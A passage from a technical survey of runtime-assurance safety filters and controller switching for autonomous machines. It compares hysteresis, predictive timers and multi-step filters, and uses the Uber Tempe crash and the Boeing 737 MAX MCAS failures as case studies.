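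Some systems return control without any gap between the two thresholds. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that always stores a complete safe plan. At each step, the monitor checks a new plan that starts with the capable policy's command. If the new plan is safe, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise, the machine follows the stored plan for another step. In one simulation, twelve robots crossed a circle to the opposite side. The monitor rejected ten plans, but every robot reached its target and no two came closer than 1.724 units, against a required minimum of 1.7. This was one run of one scenario, but it shows that a gap isn't always necessary. The robots could reach their targets without breaking the safety rule, unlike a machine whose goal lies beyond the takeover threshold.

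### Planning the return

Miller and colleagues prove that at least one optimal switching rule depends only on the machine's present state, and so has no hysteresis, provided that rewards depend only on that state and the chosen controller. This condition excludes any penalty for switching itself. When switching is penalized, the best decision also depends on which controller is already active, which can justify separate thresholds for taking over and handing back.

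*Dynamic Simplex* (Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2023) treats switching as a *semi-Markov decision process*, a sequence of decisions separated by varying lengths of time. For a self-driving car, a new decision is due when the road, the weather or the traffic changes, when a sensor fails, or when a monitor reports unusual input. The state includes the active controller and the number of past switches.

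The system uses a different method for each direction of switching. For the forward switch, it scores each controller once, as its expected speed minus its likelihood of a collision, and picks the one with the higher score. A neural network trained on 111,800 simulated drives with each controller estimates both the speed and the likelihood almost instantly.

The decision to hand back control can take longer because the fallback is already driving. The system uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates possible futures and devotes most of its computation to the promising ones. It runs 500 simulations over the next three stretches of road and applies a penalty that grows with the number of switches. The penalty affects only the return decision, so it cannot delay a takeover. A separate rule forbids returns at intersections, at roundabouts and during lane changes.

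Luo and colleagues drove four tracks in the CARLA driving simulator, thirty times each. They compared their planner with a one-way design that never returns control and a greedy design that returns it whenever the one-step score favours the capable policy. The table gives median travel times and, for the two designs that return control, the average number of returns per run.

| Track | One-way | Greedy return | Planned return |
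|---|---|---|---|
| Downtown | 251 s | 129 s, 4.5 returns | 152 s, 2.4 returns |
| Suburb | Never finished | 108 s, 1.5 returns | 111 s, 0.7 returns |
| Freeway | 565 s | 427 s, 4.7 returns | 362 s, 3.0 returns |
| Tunnel and city | 146 s | 117 s, 2.4 returns | 106 s, 1.5 returns |

Both two-way designs were much faster than the one-way design. The planner cut the number of returns by a third to a half, but the greedy design was still faster on two of the four tracks.

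The suburb track shows another risk of never handing back control. The fallback, the simulator's autopilot, never completed that track on its own, so a one-way switch left the car with a controller that could not finish the route.

Planning helped most when a camera failed permanently. The greedy design then failed to finish 33 of 120 runs, and the planner only 6. On two of the tracks, the planner returned control more often than the greedy design, so its advantage came at least partly from choosing better moments to switch, which a count of switches alone would not show.

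More planning also reduced switching. Simulating 2,000 futures per decision instead of 100 cut the car's average number of switches from 6.25 to 3.33, but each decision then took three seconds. A car can wait that long while a sound fallback is driving it. In another test, a heavy switching penalty combined with no reward for speed made the car much slower.

These results come from a simulator, and the forward switch relied on learned estimates of collision risk. Luo and colleagues say the approach cannot be verified as it stands, and that a real system would also need a proven safety test.

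### When the fallback ignores the task

Handing control back at the right time does little good if the fallback has left the machine facing the same obstacle. This often happens in *model predictive shielding*, a reinforcement learning filter that tests each proposed action by simulating the fallback. The fallback for a robot driving to a goal usually just brakes. The robot stops in front of an obstacle, the capable policy proposes driving forward again, and the filter rejects it again.

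Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measure the cost as *recovery regret*. For each state s in which the fallback acts, they compare two values:

V*(s) − Q*(s, fallback's command).

V* is the most reward that any behaviour could collect from that state. Q* is the most the machine could collect if it first executes the fallback's command and then behaves perfectly. The regret is the difference between the two, averaged over all the states the machine visits. It is zero if the fallback does the best thing for the task, and large if stopping wastes time or leads into a dead end.

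The method keeps the fallback as a safety test, but a planner chooses the commands when the filter rejects a proposal. The planner searches for a short sequence of actions that collects as much reward as possible and passes only through states from which the fallback could still stop the robot safely. If it finds no such sequence, the fallback acts. The robot can therefore drive round the obstacle while always being able to brake.

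A short plan can still lead the wrong way. In one illustration, the routes to the left and right of an obstacle look equally good to the planner, but a puddle that reduces the reward lies further along on the right. The planner adds the capable policy's estimate of future reward to the end of each plan, and that estimate is higher for the left route. Banerjee and colleagues prove that the regret bound shrinks exponentially as the plan gets longer, but the computation required grows exponentially.

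Across 13 benchmarks, the trained system used its shield 76% less often than ordinary model predictive shielding and received 29% more reward. The capable policy had also learned from the planner's routes during training, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the improvement came from better recovery.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which repeated attempts do eventually succeed. In its *Refuel* task, a rover with a small battery must cross a six-by-six grid from one corner to the other without ever running out of energy, and its movements are partly random. The shield sends the rover back to recharge just before it might get too far from a charging station. The rover then has to try again, sometimes several times, until its movements turn out favourably.

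In very short runs, a rover without a shield can do better because it often reaches the goal in under 13 steps by risking an empty battery, while the shielded rover is still turning back. The difference fades in longer runs. For example, if each attempt takes ten steps and succeeds with probability 0.3, the shielded rover succeeds within ten steps 30% of the time and within a hundred steps 97% of the time. Repeated attempts don't help the vehicle at the wall, because it moves in exactly the same way each time.

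Carr and colleagues give two conditions under which a shielded agent is certain to reach its goal eventually. The shield must block unsafe actions and any action that could make the goal unreachable, and the agent must keep trying every permitted action whenever it returns to the same state. A policy that always takes the same action in a given state does not meet the second condition. Even when both conditions hold, the theorem sets no limit on how long the agent may take.

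### Handing back to a controller with outdated memory

Many controllers have an internal memory that can be wrong by the time they regain control. The classic case is *integrator windup*. An integrator adds up the error over time so that the controller can correct a small but persistent offset. While the fallback is in control, the error persists whatever the integrator does, so the sum keeps growing.

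Suppose the vehicle's capable policy now aims for 8.5 metres, safely short of the takeover threshold at 9, and commands the velocity

v = e + 0.2·I,

where e is the distance to the goal and I is the sum of e over time. The fallback stops the vehicle at 7.5 metres for ten seconds while somebody walks past. With an error of one metre throughout, I grows from 0 to 10. When the capable policy returns, it commands 3 m/s instead of 1 m/s, and the vehicle passes the takeover threshold about 0.7 seconds later. Here the outdated memory causes the next override, although the goal itself is well within the permitted area.

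One common remedy is to freeze the integrator while another controller is driving. The other, *bumpless transfer*, sets the integrator at handback so that the capable policy's first command equals the fallback's last one. The table compares the two for a vehicle that starts from rest at 7.5 metres.

| Integrator at handback | First command | Farthest point without another override |
|---|---|---|
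| Left running, I = 10 | 3 m/s | 10.05 m, past the wall |
| Frozen, I = 0 | 1 m/s | 8.62 m |
| Bumpless transfer, I = −5 | 0 m/s | 8.5 m, with no overshoot |

Bumpless transfer gives the smoothest start but also the slowest. The vehicle takes about four seconds to cover half the distance to its goal, compared with 0.6 seconds with a frozen integrator. Smoothness is also the wrong aim for a takeover, because a fallback that began by matching the capable policy's last command would keep driving towards the wall.

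Recurrent neural networks have a similar problem. Their hidden state, carried from one step to the next, summarises what they have observed so far. If a network is paused during an override, its hidden state still describes the situation before the fallback took over, so the network may then send commands suited to full speed to a car that has since stopped.

Running the network in shadow mode keeps its observations current, but the fallback's commands may produce sequences of events that were absent from the network's training. If the network takes its own previous command as an input, it should receive the command that the machine executed, because the rejected proposal had no effect. Resetting the hidden state clears outdated information but also discards useful information, such as the presence of a pedestrian who has just walked behind a parked van. Training with occasional interruptions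 would expose the network to such handbacks.

Luo and colleagues run only one controller at a time to save computing power. Before a switch, they warm up the idle controller in shadow mode until its internal state matches the current situation. This works well for handing control back to the capable policy, because the fallback can keep driving in the meantime. But they describe the same warm-up for either controller, and before a takeover it leaves the capable policy in charge for longer. In the wall example, each second of warm-up would use up another metre, so a fallback with internal memory should run in shadow mode all the time.

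## How long to wait before the next switch

A fixed minimum time under each controller is easy to program, but the same time has to suit every situation. Half a second may be too short when the sensors are noisy and too long when a better controller is available sooner. In *A Timer-Based Hybrid Supervisor for Robust, Chatter-Free Policy Switching*, de Priester and Sanfelice (2025) instead propose computing a new waiting time at each switch when choosing among several learned policies. Separate thresholds would also stop the chattering, but unlike a timer, they would require the designer to know in advance where it occurs.

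### Choosing the policy with the highest value

Each policy has a *value function*, which estimates the total future reward from a given state if that policy stays in control, with later rewards counting for less. A simple switching rule always runs the policy with the highest value, which works well until two policies have almost equal values.

In the smallest test, the system's state is a position z on a line, with goals at −1 and 1. Policy 1 sets the velocity to −1 − z, so it approaches the left goal and slows down on the way. Policy 2 sets it to 1 − z and approaches the right goal in the same way. The reward increases as the system gets closer to either goal. By symmetry, the two policies are equally good at z = 0.

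With perfect measurements the tie is harmless, because each policy moves the system away from zero and further into the region where that policy is best. The vehicle's two controllers, by contrast, both pushed it towards the 9-metre threshold. In this example, the chattering comes from sensor error. De Priester and Sanfelice add an error of 0.3 that changes sign at every check, 20 times a second. At zero, the sensor reads 0.3, so the system uses policy 2 and moves about 0.05 to the right. The next reading is about −0.25, so the system switches to policy 1 and moves back. It keeps switching at every check and reaches neither goal.

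This noise is close to a worst case. De Priester and Sanfelice compare it to an adversary trying to cause chattering. If the sign of the error were random, the system would wander left and right in steps of about 0.05 and typically leave the noisy zone in about two seconds.

### A timer set by prediction

The timer adds a waiting period after every switch. It works as follows.

1. At a switch, the rule selects the policy with the highest value and starts a clock.
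2. A noise-free model predicts where this policy will take the system, up to a maximum waiting time.
3. At each predicted moment, the rule compares the active policy's value with that of its best rival. The wait ends at the first moment when

   (V_rival − V_active) / (|V_active| + ϵ) ≥ μ.

4. If no rival reaches this margin, the wait lasts for the maximum time.
5. After the wait, the rule switches as soon as the measured state gives another policy a higher value.

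Here μ is the relative lead that a rival needs, and is unrelated to the factor μ in the dwell-time bound. The tiny constant ϵ prevents division by zero. If the active policy's value is −0.50 and the rival's is −0.44, the rival is better by 0.06, or 12%, which is enough when μ is 0.1. The test divides by the absolute value of the active policy's value because the values are often negative. Dividing by −0.50 itself would turn the better rival's lead into −12%, and only worse rivals could pass.

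The wait depends on the starting point on the line. At zero, the model predicts that whichever policy takes over will remain the best, so the wait is the full 0.5 seconds. At 2.5, both policies move left, and policy 1 has the higher value because its goal is farther away, which makes it move faster. The model predicts that policy 2 will become better at about 1.6 and lead by 10% at about 1.55. Policy 1 reaches 1.55 in 0.32 seconds, so the wait ends then.

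The computed wait never exceeds the maximum, so the method amounts to a fixed timer that can end early. The margin μ applies only to the prediction that sets when the wait ends. After that, any lead triggers a switch, even one caused only by noise, so the wait has to be long enough for the system to move away from the tie.

### Fixed and predictive timers compared

The harder test has four goals in a plane and one policy for each. The reward includes ripples, so the shortest path is not always best, and the regions where each policy is best have irregular borders. De Priester and Sanfelice ran this test both without noise and with an alternating error of 0.1 in each coordinate. They set μ to 0.15. The maximum wait was 0.5 seconds in both tests.

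| Switching rule | Two goals on a line, noise 0.3 | Four goals in a plane, noise 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest value, no timer | Chatters near zero | Chatters, and some runs reach no goal |
| Fixed wait of 0.5 s | Not tested | Robust from most starts, trapped from others |
| Predictive wait of up to 0.5 s | Reaches a goal from every start tested | Reaches a goal from every start tested |

With the fixed timer, the system got trapped between regions near (−0.25, 0.25) and (−0.25, −0.25). One policy probably carried the system into another's region and had to keep running until the half-second was up, and the next policy then brought it back a similar distance. The early release can break such a cycle by letting a clearly better policy take over sooner. The fixed timer prevented rapid switching, but slower switching did not guarantee progress, as was also the case with the vehicle at the wall.

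Both tests simulate simple motion, in which the command directly sets the velocity, and use a model that matches that motion exactly. They do not show how well the timer would work on a machine whose model is wrong.

### What the proof assumes

De Priester and Sanfelice prove that the predictive timer rules out Zeno behaviour and that the system converges to the set of goals from any start. It still does so under measurement noise, provided that the noise is small enough. The proof requires the following:

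- The motion and the policies respond to changes in the state at a limited rate, and the value functions are continuous.
- Every policy, used alone, brings the system to its own goal or set of goals from any start.
- Each policy's value is highest at its own goal and falls steadily with distance from it.

The argument is based on how far the active policy's value is below its peak. This shortfall shrinks while the policy runs, because the policy moves the system towards its goal. It also shrinks at a switch, because the new policy has a higher value in the same state. The shrinkage at a switch requires all the policies to have the same peak value, as they do when the reward is zero at every goal. Holding a policy for longer than necessary may waste time, but it can't make the shortfall grow.

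The line test does not meet the third condition. Its reward depends on the distance to the *nearest* goal, so policy 1 scores well at first if it starts at the other policy's goal. If the reward equals minus that distance, policy 1 has a value of about −0.23 at position 1 and −0.32 at zero, although zero is closer to its own goal. The successful runs are therefore evidence about the method but do not illustrate the theorem.

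The theorem also gives no figure for "small enough". For the line test, a hand calculation shows that noise of 0.3 is too much for a wait of 0.5 seconds in the worst case. Suppose the sensor is accurate except when the timer runs out, and policy 2 has just carried the system to 0.245. A reading that is 0.3 too low gives −0.055, so policy 1 takes over. Half a second later the system is at −0.245, where a reading that is 0.3 too high switches it back to policy 2, and this cycle can repeat forever. None of the reported runs showed this cycle. A wait of more than 0.62 seconds would rule it out, because either policy would then carry the system at least 0.3 past zero from anywhere in the noisy zone.

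The published guideline for choosing the maximum wait does not reveal this problem. It says that

maximum wait > noise / highest speed.

With a top speed of 1, the line test would need a wait of more than 0.3 seconds, half of what the worst case requires. A higher top speed would make the calculated wait even shorter. The formula gives only a lower bound because it assumes that the system leaves the tie at its top speed. A designer who wants a guarantee has to use the slowest speed at which the system might leave, and allow for a policy that first has to cross the tie from the wrong side.

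The guideline for μ, by contrast, appears to be stricter than necessary in the line test. It requires μ to exceed the largest change in value that noise can cause, divided by a typical value. For positions from −3 to 3, with the largest value in that range as the typical one, μ must exceed 0.15, but the test worked with 0.1.

### Applying the timer to a safety fallback

This timer may keep any policy in control, but in runtime assurance only the fallback is safe to keep there, so the switch to the fallback has to be exempt. The prediction could still determine how long the fallback stays in control, but the formula for the wait needs to change. In the study, a policy always has the highest value when it takes over, so a rival needs some time to build up a lead. A safety filter switches to the fallback because the capable policy is about to do something unsafe, even if the capable policy has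 the higher value. At the wall, for example, a value function that rewards only progress gives the capable policy the higher value from the start. The condition in step 3 then holds immediately, the computed wait is zero, and the vehicle chatters as before.

One fix is to set a minimum wait as well as a maximum. Another is to penalize overrides in the value function, so that it reflects how bad it is to return too early. With either change, the original convergence proof no longer applies, because the fallback does not lead to the goal. Safety would still depend on the forward test.

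### One second before braking

A timer in an Uber test vehicle delayed the takeover itself. On the evening of 18 March 2018, the vehicle, a modified Volvo, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and a human operator was supposed to watch the road and intervene. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a detailed timeline of the software's actions.

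The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber called *action suppression*. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The software did not sound an alert when the delay began.

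| Time before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Radar detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 44.7 mph | The classification alternates between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | The software plans to steer around an unknown object |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | The object is now fully in the vehicle's path, and action suppression begins |
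| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | Suppression ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 39.0 mph | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The vehicle travelled about 19 metres during the one-second suppression period. It slowed slightly, but only because of an earlier plan to slow down for a right turn. The operator had been looking down, and according to her phone records she was streaming a television show. So during the delay, neither a working fallback nor an attentive human was in control.

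Even after the delay, the software did not brake hard. Uber had designed it to use maximum braking only if that would prevent the collision, not just to make the impact less severe. A rough calculation shows that removing the delay alone would have achieved little, because the brakes also built up gradually. When suppression began, the vehicle was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had immediately braked as hard as its limits allowed, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph instead of 39, because deceleration could increase at no more than 5 m/s³ and so took 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum. With a limit of 20 m/s³, which Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 24 mph.

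The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking had no such delay, but Uber's system switched it off while the software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming perfect sensors. The factory system braked 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, avoided the collision in 17 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre may be technically reasonable in a system that is still being developed and produces false alarms. It criticised the suppression because it removed layers of protection, particularly when combined with the decision not to brake for an unavoidable crash. Uber later shortened the delay in stages and then removed it. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at up to 25 mph instead of 45, so the result does not show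 that the delay was unnecessary at the original speed.

The late reaction also had an earlier cause that the timer did not address. Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of her positions and treated her as a new object, so it never identified that she was crossing the road. The revised software keeps the record when the classification changes. In Uber's simulation of the same scene, it recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started to brake more than 4 seconds before it.

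### Five seconds before trimming again

In the Boeing 737 MAX, a timer separated repeated commands from the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the aircraft flew at a high *angle of attack* (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Its purpose was to make the control column feel heavier in certain manoeuvres, as the regulations required, so it was not a fallback in the sense of runtime assurance. But it could act against the pilots, and the pilots and MCAS then took turns moving the stabiliser.

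The final review by the US aviation regulator (FAA, 2022) describes how the original design allowed this. MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. If that sensor was faulty and kept giving high readings, the following cycle could repeat without limit.

1. MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down.
2. The pilots used the electric trim switches on the control wheel to bring the nose back up.
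3. When they released the switches, MCAS reset.
4. Five seconds later, if the sensor still reported a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Any correction, however short, was enough to start the next cycle. The wait kept successive commands apart, so there was no chattering in the usual sense, and a check of the switching rate would not have revealed a problem. But the broken sensor would have given the same faulty reading however long the wait, so the same command followed after five seconds. In the line test, by contrast, waiting half a second helps because the system moves away from the tie in the meantime.

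Each command also moved the stabiliser by a further amount, whatever its current position. At low speed, a full command moved it 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds. If the pilots reversed only 1.5 degrees each time, every cycle would leave the stabiliser another degree out of position. The FAA found that several commands could move it so far that the crew could no longer compensate with the control column alone. So limiting how often a controller acts is not enough if its effects accumulate.

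Two of the aircraft, Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed after sensor faults of this kind. The first crash, in October 2018, killed 189 people, and the second, in March 2019, killed 157. The flight data from the Ethiopian aircraft show the five-second pattern. According to the BEA, the French investigators, an automatic nose-down command came about five seconds after the crew's last nose-up input and lasted about five seconds. It moved the stabiliser from 2.3 units to 1, and the aircraft began to descend within three seconds. An earlier automatic command came after the same delay but did not move the stabiliser.

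The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight had encountered the same fault and landed safely. They used the cut-out switches to disconnect the stabiliser motor, so MCAS could no longer move the stabiliser.

Boeing's redesign removed the five-second wait. MCAS may now act only once each time the measured angle of attack rises above the threshold, and it resets only after the angle has fallen far enough below that threshold, which is a form of hysteresis. If a sensor is stuck at a high reading, the measured angle never falls, so MCAS cannot act a second time. The pilots can pause a command with the trim switches, but the total movement cannot exceed that of a single full command.

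The new software also compares both angle-of-attack sensors and blocks MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, so a single faulty sensor should no longer trigger even the first command. A separate limit stops the stabiliser before it moves too far for the pilots to control the aircraft's pitch with the column.

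## Smoother corrections and longer look-ahead

Timers and separate thresholds make handovers rarer, but each handover still jumps from one command to another. A filter can avoid the jump by starting earlier, when a small correction is still enough. Suppose the car from the first example drives towards the wall at 20 m/s and the capable policy holds that speed. If the filter starts braking as late as possible, 25 metres from the wall, it needs the full 8 m/s² for 2.5 seconds. If it starts at 50 metres, it needs only 4 m/s², for 5 seconds.

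Most filters measure a correction by its square, so large corrections count for more. On this measure, late braking totals 8² × 2.5 = 160 and early braking 4² × 5 = 80. Early braking halves the total, but it overrides the policy for twice as long, and the car stops 1.25 seconds later.

### Planning over several steps

At every step, a predictive filter plans a whole sequence of commands u₀, u₁, … but applies only the first. If k is the capable policy, the standard version minimises

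‖k(x₀) − u₀‖².

The filter requires the rest of the plan to be safe but doesn't penalize corrections there, so it lets the policy continue up to the limit and then stops it abruptly.

*Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* counts the later corrections too, by minimising

w₀‖k(x₀) − u₀‖² + w₁‖k(x₁) − u₁‖² + … + w_{M−1}‖k(x_{M−1}) − u_{M−1}‖².

M is the number of steps that count. In the experiments, the weights w shrink by 15% per step because predictions get less reliable further ahead. Setting M = 1 gives the standard filter. The safety constraints are the same for every M, so the safety proof still holds. It shows that if a safe plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step, as long as the model's error stays within a known bound.

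The filter has to predict the policy's future proposals, so it runs the policy on a model of the machine for M steps. A wrong prediction makes the corrections less suitable but not less safe. The method does not work with a human operator, because the filter has no way to obtain a person's choices in a simulated future.

Earlier work had described chattering only in words, so Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues proposed a measure for it. They divide the change in the command between consecutive steps by the length of a step, then take the square root of the sum of the squares of these values. They tested the filter on a small drone flying along a line, with target positions as the commands. The capable policy was meant to swing the drone 1.5 metres to either side, while the filter had to keep it within 0.75 metres and below 0.5 m/s. The figures are averages over five flights.

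| Filter | Rate of change of the command (m/s) | Largest correction (m) | Corrected steps, out of 497 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.59 | – | – |
| M = 1 | 30.26 | 0.46 | 76 |
| M = 2 | 23.21 | 0.45 | 81 |
| M = 5 | 13.69 | 0.42 | 175 |
| M = 10 | 6.18 | 0.30 | 194 |
| M = 1, with a penalty on command changes | 15.86 | 0.44 | 299 |

With M = 10, the drone's swings near the limit shrank from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres. The filter corrected about two and a half times as many steps as with M = 1, but more gently. Some chattering remained, since the command still changed more than twice as fast as it did without a filter.

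The last row shows a more obvious remedy, penalising changes in the command directly. This halved the chattering, but the filter corrected four times as many steps because it also smoothed commands that were already safe. In a simulation of a fast but harmless motion, it pulled the machine well off its path, while the other filters did not alter the motion.

Looking ahead takes more computation. Solving the planning problem took about 7% longer with M = 2, 22% longer with M = 5 and 60% longer with M = 10. A more accurate model does not replace looking ahead, because the one-step filter chattered even in a simulation whose model was almost exact.

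### A wheeled loader at its first obstacle

The same defect can stop a machine. *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (Roullier, Chevet and colleagues, 2026) compares three predictive filters for a 23-tonne construction machine that steers by bending in the middle. The capable policy is a neural network that follows a given path and ignores obstacles. The filter corrects the network's speed and steering commands four times a second. The table shows one simulated course with several obstacles on the path.

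| | One-step | Multi-step | Multi-step with a position term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | Never passed the first obstacle | 177 s | 137 s |
| Mean distance from the moving reference point | 1.65 m, up to the first obstacle | 3.60 m | 1.49 m |
| Smallest gap to an obstacle | 0.17 m | 1.59 m | 1.08 m |
| Mean change to the proposed speed | 1.30 m/s | 0.01 m/s | 0.02 m/s |
| Mean change to the proposed steering angle | 0.027 rad | 0.072 rad | 0.082 rad |

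The one-step filter started to chatter in front of the first obstacle after 27 seconds and stayed there. It changed the speed a lot and the steering very little, while the other two filters did the opposite. Slowing down was probably the smallest correction at each moment, and a turn helps only seconds later, once the machine is past the obstacle. All three filters included the same penalty on command changes, so that penalty alone did not prevent the chattering.

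The plain multi-step filter got round the obstacles but strayed far from the path. It compares only commands, and the policy's proposals belong to the path the machine would have taken without the filter. After a detour the machine is somewhere else, and copying those commands does not bring it back. The third filter therefore minimises, over all planned steps,

τ·(difference in commands)² + (1 − τ)·(difference in position, heading and speed)².

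The weight τ is close to 1 while the planned path stays near the policy's predicted path, and falls towards 0 as the two paths separate. The filter then stops copying commands and steers both halves of the machine back.

Roullier and colleagues ran only this third filter on the real loader. They drew a path 0.75 metres from the walls of a corridor, too close for a machine 3 metres wide. The filter kept the side of the loader about half a metre from the walls and then returned the loader to the path. Each update took 0.28 seconds on average, slightly more than the planned 0.25. The filter could keep up because it predicted the loader's motion with a few simple equations, plus a safety margin for their errors, instead of the neural model used in training.

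### Learning the cost of later corrections

A filter can also learn in advance how much correction each state will lead to. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, train a network W(x) to estimate the smallest total of squared corrections still to come from state x. For the car, W would be high at full speed 30 metres from the wall and low at 100 metres. For each possible command u, which leads to a next state x′, the filter computes

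r = W(x′) − W(x) + ‖u − k(x)‖².

If W is exact, r is the extra correction that this command causes in the long run, which is zero for the best command. The filter looks for a command close to the proposal and adds a penalty when r exceeds a small tolerance. It may change a command that is safe now if that command would require larger corrections later.

The barrier condition from the ordinary CBF filter stays in force. A badly trained network can therefore waste effort, but it cannot make the machine unsafe, provided that the model of the machine is correct and a permitted command always exists. The values of r also give a check on performance. When they are added up along a run, the intermediate values of W cancel, so the total correction is at most

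W(start) − W(end) + (number of steps × tolerance) + (all excesses over the tolerance).

In a simulation of a drone flying around two spheres, the method made half as much total correction as an ordinary CBF filter, averaged over 100 new starting points. Three separately trained networks gave consistent results, and the filter needed less computation during flight than the predictive filter in the same test. However, W describes one fixed policy, so its estimates go out of date if the policy keeps learning. The tests also used only one arrangement of obstacles.

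### Choosing a command, a verdict or a switching time

Filters that simulate a fallback can be short-sighted in another way, because they may reject a safe policy when the fallback would fail to keep the machine safe. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three such filters, all of which use a fallback that can bring the machine to a set of states where it stays safe indefinitely.

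| Filter | What it chooses | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | A command | Finds the command closest to the proposal that keeps the fallback able to recover |
| Model predictive shielding | Accept or reject | Accepts if the fallback could recover after one more step of the policy |
| Gatekeeper | A switching time | Finds the longest time the policy can run before a successful recovery |

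Gatekeeper simulates the policy for a time T and then the fallback. The run is valid if it breaks no rule and ends in the safe set. Gatekeeper tries different values of T up to a fixed horizon, and the policy stays in control if the run is valid for any T above zero. Shielding tests only one value of T, the length of a single step. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts the policy in every state where shielding does.

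The difference matters when the fallback would fail soon but work again later. In the version of the earlier corridor example where only the capable policy can get back home, shielding never lets the policy leave. Gatekeeper simulates two steps, which end with the machine back home, so it lets the policy run.

Kim and colleagues simulated a similar situation in a hallway. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through it at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. The fallback drives the robot into a pocket in the side wall. The figures are averages over five random starts.

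| Filter | Time under the unchanged policy | Reached the goal | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | 28.8% | No | 10.3 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 1.3 ms |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 10.9 ms, or 1.3 ms with parallel simulation |

With backup CBF and shielding, the robot went back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, while with gatekeeper it waited for the obstacle's first pass and then drove to the goal. In a motorway simulation, all three filters completed the task, but backup CBF and shielding made the car leave a clear lane. A vehicle in the next lane was probably about to block the fallback's escape route, so both filters used the route while it was still open.

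In exchange for its advantage, gatekeeper leaves the robot with no fallback while it is too far from the pocket to return and has not yet reached the goal. Safety then depends on the policy and the obstacle both behaving as predicted. Shielding avoids such stretches because it lets the policy continue only if the fallback could take over after the next step. Gatekeeper's switches are also still abrupt, and with a short horizon it behaves almost like shielding.

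### Blending the two commands

A CBF filter's command is continuous, but its rate of change jumps when the filter starts to correct. This matters when the command is a target velocity that a second controller must make a heavy robot follow, because that controller works best when it has the target's rate of change as an input.

Smaili and Berkane (2025), in *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering*, remove the kink by multiplying the usual correction by two weights:

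u = k − φ_δ(h)·φ_μ(η)·η·G⁻¹gᵀ∇h / (∇hᵀgG⁻¹gᵀ∇h).

As before, h measures the distance from the edge of the safe set, and η is the margin by which the proposal satisfies the barrier condition. The first weight is 1 at the edge and falls to 0 where h reaches δ, the range of the robot's sensors. The second is 1 if the proposal violates the barrier condition and falls to 0 as η grows to μ. In between, both weights follow the curve 1 − 3s² + 2s³, where s is h/δ for the first and η/μ for the second.

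Suppose a policy proposes that a vehicle approach a wall at 1 m/s, where h is the distance to the wall in metres, γ(h) = 2h, δ = 1 and μ = 0.5. At 0.25 metres from the wall, the ordinary filter allows 0.5 m/s and the blended filter allows about 0.58 m/s. Both speeds fall to zero at the wall. At 0.6 metres, the ordinary filter leaves the speed at 1 m/s, but the blended filter raises it to about 1.05 m/s. This happens because the formula pulls η towards zero from both sides, which slightly increases a proposed speed that is safe but close to the limit. The vehicle still cannot cross the boundary, but a designer might not expect a safety filter to speed it up.

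In simulation, the smooth command was easier for the second controller to follow. When that controller used the target's rate of change, a drone could follow the target with tilt gains of 2 to 5. Without the rate of change, comparable tracking needed a gain of up to 150, which also amplifies disturbances.

Safety depends on where and how the smoothing is applied. Malik tested a filter that received smoothed measurements. Its command was perfectly steady in every run, but none of the runs was safe, and the machine ended up 176 metres past the boundary on average. The smoothing had removed the command's immediate effect from the safety condition, so the filter could not correct the command. Even Malik's own method was safe in only 92% of runs with a type of smoothing that delayed braking, compared with 100% with a faster type.

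### Steering by predicted safety

A learned filter can steer gradually without a formula for the safe set. It learns a value Q(x, u), the smallest safety margin the machine will ever have if it takes action u now and the safest actions afterwards. For a racing car, the margin might be the distance to the edge of the track. A hard-switching filter leaves the driver alone until the best available value reaches zero, and then applies the safest action whatever the driver is doing. A gradual filter instead picks the action closest to the driver's that satisfies

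Q(x, u) ≥ β·Q(x, safest action).

With β = 0.9, each action must preserve at least 90% of the best available margin, so the restriction tightens before the margin is gone. Unlike a multi-step predictive filter, this one does not have to predict what the driver will do next.

Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, tested the idea with 83 people in a realistic racing simulator. Drivers felt more in control, more comfortable and more satisfied with the gradual filter than with a hard-switching one, and it kept them at least as safe. However, barrier filters in general usually protect a smaller safe set than a last-moment switch can.

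In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (Chuang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a robot hand with 16 joints moves an object to one position after another without dropping it. The study compares hard switching, gradual filtering and a third design, a *residual* filter. This is a second network that adds a correction δ to every action. In each step until the object falls, it earns a reward of

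1 / (1 + w‖δ‖²/16).

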